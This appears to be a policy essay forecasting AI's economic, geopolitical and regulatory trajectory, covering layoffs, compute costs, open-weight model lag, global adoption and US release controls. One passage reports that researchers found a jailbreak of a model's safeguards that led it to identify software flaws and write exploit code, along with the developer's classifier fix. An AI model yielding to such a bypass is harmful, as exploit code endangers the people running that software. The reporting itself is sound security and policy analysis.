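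Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that jobs have changed much more slowly than tools. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that customers can rely on. AI speeds up the coding, but they expect the other two parts to remain hard to automate even as models improve. They suggest that executives are prone to miss this because a chief executive can make a prototype in an afternoon without seeing the other 90% of the work.

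Their main evidence is that few layoffs can be traced to AI. Since March 2025, New York State's mass-layoff notice has included a box for employers to tick if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 workers, about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people laid off. When the social media company Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, its chief executive cited AI, but an activist investor had just demanded savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality products division.

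The filings may miss some cases, because a company gains nothing by ticking the box. Layoffs are also a poor measure of replacement, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, since research suggests that AI affects employment mostly through slower hiring. This weakens their evidence, because an employer who stopped recruiting junior engineers would not appear in New York's count. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers used AI, so the cause is unsettled.

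One survey in the essay partly supports each side. Of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think executives are believing a misleading story. But the same figures show that many firms will reorganise before the technology is ready, which is roughly what people who stress competition would predict.

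Coding agents are not yet a test of the remote-worker argument, because they do not do the whole job. According to Kapoor and colleagues, AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks is growing. When the researchers had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

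### Which barriers would better AI remove?

Outside software, most organisations have adopted AI without delegating much work to it. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 88% of organisations have adopted AI, but that fewer than 10% had deployed agents in nearly every business function. Measured productivity gains are also modest. In a survey of 750 corporate executives summarised by Best Practice AI (2026), more than half of firms had invested in AI, and executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. Those results fit the four-country survey, in which most executives had seen no effect on staffing or sales per employee.

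How fast the use of agents grows will depend on why it is low now. If firms hold back because agents make too many mistakes, better models will solve the problem, and adoption could jump within a year or two. Better models will help much less if the obstacle is law, custom or construction time.

Liability is mostly a barrier that better AI doesn't remove. Even if a diagnostic system rarely misses a tumour, courts, insurers or legislators must still settle who pays when it does. Accuracy helps indirectly, since insurers charge less for smaller risks. Improving AI does even less to remove bans. A school district can forbid chatbots however well they teach, and Kapoor and colleagues point to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. Public distrust makes such rules easier to pass.

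Shortages of computing power lie somewhere in between. Millions of AI workers would need chips and electricity, and building a power plant can take longer than training a model. Developers can get more work out of the same chips by making models more efficient, but cheaper AI also attracts more users, so the shortage may persist.

Kapoor and colleagues think the lag in adoption can change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. The lag therefore depends partly on political choices, which makes it harder to forecast from the history of electricity.

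### What to measure by 2028

According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. People could disagree about whether a product met that description, so a numerical test would be better.

The most useful number is the share of firms that let agents carry out work in each business function, because the two sides' forecasts for it differ so much. It was in single digits in 2026. A fair test also requires that AI has improved enough, for example that agents can reliably finish almost any five-day freelance software job, as in the moderate scenario. Otherwise, low adoption in 2028 would show only that the agents were not good enough.

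If agents reach that level but fewer than about a fifth of firms use them in most functions at the end of 2028, the case for a long lag will be much stronger. If more than half of firms do, including in finance and legal work, where mistakes are expensive, the remote-worker argument will be more convincing. Labour productivity should then be growing by about 3% a year, a rate economists expect only with rapid progress.

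## Will the ability to build the most capable AI stay with a few developers?

Foreign-policy experts surveyed by CFR in 2026 were almost evenly split on this question. 46% leaned towards predicting that the ability to build frontier AI will be concentrated in 2035, and 54% that it will be dispersed. Brandt and Segal report that only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, while the rest clustered towards the two ends.

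The 54% includes everyone who answered on the dispersed side of the midpoint, so they did not all predict dozens of developers. Someone who expected ten developers could reasonably have chosen 30 or 70 on the scale. Even the present is hard to place on it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all build models at or near the frontier, which is more than the "two to three" developers at one end and far fewer than the dozens at the other.

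The majority view in the survey depends on older respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57% expected concentration, so a younger sample would probably have had a majority expecting it. Brandt and Segal don't explain the difference, and the survey doesn't show which age group knows more about the cost of building AI.

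### Two views of the cost

CFR suggests that the two camps hold incompatible views of how AI will develop. One expects progress to keep requiring more chips, power and money, which few developers can afford. The other expects better algorithms or chips to make frontier models cheaper to build. Published weights also help developers who are behind, because they can start from someone else's trained model.

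The case for concentration starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Each equal step in ability requires multiplying the computing power, not just adding to it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from 38 tests on one scale and described the relationship as

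*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is the number of calculations in its training and *b* reflects the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To gain 0.55 points from computing power alone, a developer would need e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much.

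Better algorithms raise *b*, so a developer can reach the same score with fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. With *k* at 0.168, that reduces the calculations needed for a given score by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is rough because *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Their results range from no yearly reduction to a factor of 50.

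The leaders have meanwhile kept using more computing power. According to Our World in Data, the amount used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Suppose that training a frontier model takes $100 million worth of computing in 2026, an invented figure. If both trends continue and the price of a calculation stays the same, the costs diverge quickly:

| Year | Matching the 2026 frontier | Training a model at that year's frontier |
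|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2027 | $17 million | $430 million |
| 2028 | $2.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| 2029 | $460,000 | $8 billion |
| 2030 | $77,000 | $34 billion |

Cheaper chips would lower the costs in both columns by the same proportion. By 2030, a university department could afford to match the 2026 frontier, but only the richest companies and states could pay for the newest model. A developer willing to stay a year behind would pay about $1.3 billion in 2030 to match the 2029 frontier, one twenty-sixth of what the leader would pay. The last column is the relevant one for CFR's question, because the frontier moves and cheaper access to older capabilities does not by itself bring more developers to it.

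### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag of open-weight models shows how soon followers reproduce what the leaders have done. Researchers usually measure this lag by looking backward. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier models were as capable as the follower's models are now. It is harder to predict how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, because that depends on future chips, staff and algorithms.

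Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and compares the best open-weight model available on each day with earlier frontier models. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind the frontier on this index.

Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times with resampled test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this generous rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. If the open model must score higher outright, the 2026 lag is six months.

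Even six months may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. It also notes that the leading laboratories do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

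Results for particular skills fall in between. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag at six to seven months. All these figures are at the short end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Followers have stayed fairly close, but the lag has not shrunk steadily since early 2025.

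Open models could stay close behind the most capable models even if few developers were able to build open models that good. For example, if three companies published weights and everyone else used them, the lag could stay at six months while the number of developers able to build such models barely grew.

The answer to CFR's question therefore depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. Only a handful of American companies qualify if a developer must have one of the best models, but several Chinese companies also qualify if it can be six to nine months behind.

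### Can developers with fewer chips catch up?

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the lag. A developer with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the leader's computing power would score 0.39 points lower (0.168 × ln 10). A frontier that rises by 0.55 points a year gains that much in about eight months. This is close to the lag on private tests, which suggests that computing power could explain most of the gap.

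According to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways to make up for such a gap.

A poorer laboratory could invent better algorithms. Scarcity encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced notable innovations. But richer laboratories can buy more of the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, and can pay more for talent. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models.

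Copying a method is easier than inventing it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some using several times less computing power for training. But leaders can also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept working.

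The most promising route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho thinks this can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works less well as the new model gets smaller. Among models trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Leading developers can also block distillation by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers.

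Ho concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot fully compensate for having less, although another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that followers can stay close to the leaders more easily than they can overtake them.

### What Anthropic's figures change

In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that suggest the frontier is less expensive to reach than it had seemed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.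 Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and thinks public estimates of the computing used to train Claude are typically too high.

For comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used at most 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, whereas GPT-6 Astra used about 160 times as much. A developer with good algorithms can evidently compete without the world's largest training run.

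However, Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all, and a reply to backslashN's post pointed out that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing power. The figures also leave out experiments, which use most of the leading laboratories' computing power. Ho found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

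If progress depends more on algorithms, it matters who can discover them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45. By this formula, a laboratory with the same research labour as the leader but a tenth of the computing would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed, and would have to make up the difference by copying or distillation.

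Some algorithms also work better in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a technique saves about 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A follower who copied it would gain less than the leader. Leaders can also run more copies of their best models to help with research, and Ho expects this advantage to grow over the next few years. Algorithmic progress therefore helps more developers build the most capable AI only if the algorithms spread and work almost as well on a smaller budget.

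### Chips, power and money

Chip supply currently favours the US. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the US had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, compared with China's 15%. This is a measure of the chips used to train and run AI. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese factories trail in making AI chips, although companies can also rent foreign computing power or smuggle chips. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years but is much less sure about the longer run. CFR's respondents were forecasting nine years ahead, which gives China far more time to build its own supply.

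Electricity supply may also restrain the leading developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that LEAP panellists made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expects the worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expect 86 and the public 83.

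The experts' forecast implies that capacity will grow about 17% a year, compared with 4.3-fold yearly growth in training computing. At those rates, capacity would multiply by 2.6 over six years and training computing by more than 6,000. More efficient chips and a larger share of capacity for training could cover only part of that difference, so the $34 billion in the table is probably too high for 2030. Slower growth among the leading developers would give others time to catch up, unless the leaders had already reserved most of the new chips and electricity.

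Competition from open models also affects who can pay to build the most capable AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and cost up to 50 times less.

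*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how open-weight models affect closed developers. The capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved over the period it covers. In its economic model, this doubles the competitive pressure that makes a closed model lose value, from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year. Developers would then have less time to earn back the cost of each model. The richest companies could absorb the losses, but smaller closed laboratories might stop competing at the frontier. Publishing weights could therefore spread the use of AI while reducing the number of companies that train the best models.

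The median forecast among LEAP's experts is that leading AI companies will be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. High valuations help companies raise money for chips, which favours those already at the frontier. But the value per employee doesn't show how many leading companies there will be.

The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and superforecasters by the end of 2033. The success of such companies would be evidence that few people are needed to profit from AI, but little evidence about how many can build it, because they would probably rent or download somebody else's model.

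### Events that could change the answer

Respondents' answers about the events on CFR's list show which way they think each one would push, not how likely they think it is.

| Event | Respondents' expected effect on the ability to build frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Nationalisation of a frontier laboratory | More than 60% expect concentration |
| Serious accident affecting national security or public safety | More than 60% expect concentration |
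| Conflict between the US and China | 53% expect concentration |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% dispersion, 54% little effect |
| Major open release of a frontier model | More than 65% expect dispersion |
| Alliance of poorer countries to share computing power | More than 65% expect dispersion |

Brandt and Segal suggest that a conflict would make both governments invest more and guard their advances more closely. They think respondents may have been thinking of nuclear arms control when they considered a treaty, since such an agreement would limit the number of developers.

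One event on the list has arguably happened. In July 2026, about a month after the survey closed, Moonshot released a model that Axios described as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The release cast some doubt on his estimate, but a model can rival others on some benchmarks without matching them everywhere, and Epoch AI still found in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

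Future open releases depend on decisions that companies often reverse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was moving towards closed ones, though it planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of favouring closed releases. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. Because so few companies publish weights near the frontier, the open-weight lag could double within a year if two or three of them stopped, even if their own closed models kept improving.

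## Who will be able to use the most capable AI?

By 2030, most internet users will probably be able to use AI as good as the best models of 2026, often for free. Fewer will be able to use the best models of 2030. Access to those will depend on what they cost, how much computing power is available to run them, whom their developers choose to serve and perhaps users' nationality.

### Use in rich and poor countries

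Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the US, which ranked 21st despite being home to most of the leading developers, according to *微软报告* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's data on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, the Thai news service RYT9 reported in September 2026.

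Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with the Global South, where most people live. The figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South's rate as a share of the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
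| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap between the North and the South has widened by almost three percentage points, which is why Microsoft describes the North as pulling further ahead. But proportional growth has been nearly the same, at 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

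OpenAI gives a more hopeful picture by measuring relative growth. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the company reports that since July 2023 its weekly users have multiplied fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy. An earlier OpenAI study found that adoption was growing over four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in wealthier ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*. High growth rates are easier to reach from a low starting point. The share of people in Thailand who use AI grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest rises in Microsoft's data, but only from about 9% to 12.4%. The Global North gained more percentage points over the same period.

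Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption levels are less certain than its country rankings. The company takes anonymous usage data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment matters most where few people use Microsoft software. In the US, the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI, far above Microsoft's estimate.

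### Why the South is behind

About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90% in the Global North. Roughly 23% of internet users in the South and 31% in the North used AI in early 2026. If the South had the North's level of internet access and 23% of its internet users still used AI, about 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%, which would close nearly half of the gap with the North. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages, but it suggests that cheaper AI alone would not close the gap.

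A lack of basic digital skills is a larger obstacle than a lack of electricity. In the South, 89% of people have electricity, but 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 70% of people in the North.

Better models have already lowered the language barrier to using AI. On a common test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023, while GPT-4o scored nine points lower in 2024. Microsoft credits such improvements for part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, where it found 12 of the 15 countries with the fastest growth. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

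Microsoft does not project its figures to 2030. If both groups keep gaining percentage points at the rate of the year to mid-2026, about 55% of working-age people in the North and 30% in the South will use AI at the end of 2030. The South's share would then be roughly the same as the North's today. The North's growth could slow before the South's as it runs out of new users, and the gap would then begin to close.

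### Differences within countries

Some differences within countries are as large as those between rich and poor ones. In *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, Microsoft puts average AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. Nearly all rural Americans have electricity and most have the internet, yet they use AI at about the same rate as people in the Global South. Their jobs and age probably matter more than access. Counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6%, compared with 20.3% in other counties, and some college towns have rates similar to those of the leading countries.

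A country's total use of AI can be high even if only a small share of its people use it. India accounted for 5.8% of all use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in November 2025, second only to the US. But India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its use per person was below the world average, and Anthropic found that use within the country was concentrated.

People who start using AI early may also keep an advantage after others gain access. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that, in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people got better results the longer they had used Claude, which could widen inequality. Practice may not fully explain this, because people who get poor results are more likely to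 give up, so the long-term users are those who were more successful.

### Price and computing power

Microsoft counts all users equally in its figures, whether they use an old free model or the best one on sale. OpenAI's free plan and its cheap Go plan have helped ChatGPT spread in poorer countries, but developers usually charge for heavy use of their strongest models. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4% of monthly pay for someone who earns $5,000 and 10% for someone who earns $200.

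Developers also ration their best models among paying customers. When Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits to use it, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic does not give a reason, but such limits make sense when a model needs a lot of computing power and many people want it.

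Rationing will matter more as people use agents, because an agent working on a software project may run all day, while a chatbot answers a question in seconds. In 2030, a student with a free account and a bank with a large contract could both have access to the same model, but the student might get ten minutes of its work a day and the bank the equivalent of ten thousand full-time staff. Counting the countries where a model is sold would not show that difference.

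### How access to the best models narrowed in 2026

The restrictions of 2026 began on 9 June, when Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

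Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented".

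According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that when it repeated the test, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could also write the exploit code. If so, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, though it reports that testers at the US Commerce Department judged Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong.

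On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. For example, the company promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

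Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a paying customer who can use Fable 5 to write a contract may get the weaker model when fixing a security flaw. Companies that use Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

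The order lasted only 18 days, but it showed that access to a closed model can depend on nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to verify their users' identities. A company that did so could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. That would make the order less disruptive for Americans and probably easier for a government to keep in force.

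### Cheap access for all, or tiers?

People who expect cheap, nearly universal access can point to falling costs and open-weight models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and they are hard to restrict because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if it can order an American company to cut off foreign users.

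DeepSeek's popularity shows how open models can reach people whom American companies serve poorly. The Chinese company has 89% of its home market, and people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people elsewhere, according to The Decoder. Digital Today reports that Microsoft credits DeepSeek with lowering economic and technical barriers. Restricting American models would probably send more users to Chinese ones, which gives the US government a reason to limit such restrictions.

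The main argument for tiered access is security. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals, giving it to defenders first lets them repair the flaws before attackers have the same tool. This head start lasts about half a year, until attackers can download a comparable open model. This kind of tier therefore only delays wider access, and the developer has to impose it again with every release.

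Putting American or allied organisations first is harder to defend on these grounds. A hospital in Kenya and one in Canada may run the same software, and if only the Canadian hospital can use the new model to check its systems, the Kenyan one becomes the easier target. A government might reply that every additional partner makes theft or misuse more likely, and that it can vet domestic organisations more easily than foreign ones. Those concerns justify choosing foreign partners carefully, but not excluding whole countries.

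How much a delay in getting the newest AI matters depends on what people use it for. A model from 2029 may identify a farmer's crop disease as reliably as one from 2030. But a software company whose rivals have the newest model may lose customers even if its own AI is excellent by today's standards. Cheap access to older models could therefore give poorer countries most of the benefits in education and basic medicine but leave them at a disadvantage in export industries.

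In 2030, older and smaller models should be available almost everywhere at little cost. The newest ones will probably be on general sale too, because developers need the revenue, but with limits on usage and on dangerous tasks such as hacking. More people could be excluded because of their nationality, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of customers, and cutting them off proved hard to sustain for even three weeks. This forecast would change if safeguards could no longer make a public version of the best models safe enough, or if computing power became so scarce that developers could sell all of it to a few large customers.

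### Who do experts expect to gain?

Most of CFR's respondents doubt that poorer countries will get much of the economic benefit by 2035. CFR reports in its summary of the survey that 68% expect the productivity gains from AI to be concentrated among advanced economies or a small number of private actors. In the full results, Brandt and Segal give a lower figure, writing that a little more than 50% expect the gains to go to "a few in the most developed economies".

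The two figures probably cover different answers to the same question. Respondents to the CFR questionnaire chose among several predictions of how productivity gains would be distributed, including concentration among a few private actors, wherever they are, and concentration among advanced economies. The 68% appears to combine these two answers, while the lower figure appears to include only the second. If so, about one in six respondents expects a few companies or investors to take most of the gains, regardless of country. The other 32% chose answers such as large gains for some parts of the Global South or a broad spread across all economies.

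CFR also reports that 64% think the Global South can benefit meaningfully only if developers move to AI that needs less data, energy and computing power. But respondents had to suppose that new routes to development did emerge for the Global South, and choose the most likely cause from four options, none of which mentioned AI that uses fewer resources. Three of the options were playing the major AI powers off against each other, aid or licences from rich countries, and the South having its own AI infrastructure. The fourth, which was closest to CFR's description, was AI becoming a general-purpose technology that is "accessible at low cost", which would let countries skip stages of development. If the 64% chose that option, they may have meant only that AI will get cheaper, as it already has.

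Hardly any respondents live in the countries concerned. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1% of those who gave a location. Experts there might know more about local obstacles or ways around them.

The survey also suggests why many people could use AI without benefiting much from it. Respondents expected white-collar work, including information technology (IT) and back-office services, to suffer most from AI. India is the world's largest exporter of IT services, so Indian firms could adopt AI quickly and still lose business if their foreign clients used it to do the same work themselves. Respondents were more optimistic about health care and scientific discovery, where a country can benefit from AI even if it sells none of the results abroad.

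## How far will governments control AI, alone or together?

The median expert on the LEAP panel gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, up from 25% by 2028 and rising to 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% for 2030. The experts' figures imply that if no government has acted by 2028, there is a one-in-three chance that one will by 2030 (25 percentage points out of the remaining 75).

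The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the US government began to intervene in releases.

### What counts as a restriction

The question covers only a model's initial release to the public, so a government order to hold back a finished model would count, but an order to withdraw one already in use would not. The US order of 12 June that cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came three days after their release. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore did not count it, though the same order a week earlier would probably have settled the question.

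Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They thought the EU might act first, using powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected one later argued that voluntary restraint makes state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether its makers may release it.

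Voluntary restraint can make government action unnecessary only if every leading developer holds back. If one company released a comparable model without safeguards, governments would have a reason to act, however careful its competitors were.

### Did the GPT-5.6 delay meet the condition?

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it did so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

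This case concerned an initial release, so it comes closer to meeting the condition than the order against Anthropic did. But it is unclear whether a request that a company accepts counts as a government restriction. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would monitor news about GPT-5.6. If a request is enough, the condition was met within weeks of the survey. If it requires a binding order, the US could delay every new model by request until 2030 without meeting it.

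### American control without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models before release. One clause rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

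Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the US now licenses frontier models in practice. The government influences what standards they must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

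Legal commentators disagree about what the order makes possible. One article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order builds the "scaffolding" for mandatory review, including a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities. Another article there argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute. But courts can rule only if someone sues, and a developer might prefer a two-week delay to a lawsuit that could last longer than its model stays at the frontier, especially if the developer also sells to the government.

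The White House has added voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord in September 2026 and have since agreed to deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors' work has no deadline. The task force behind the accord has also told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

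These arrangements make further delays likely under the present administration. They may make a formal ban less likely, since the government has little need to issue an order if requests work. A new president could easily abandon them in January 2029.

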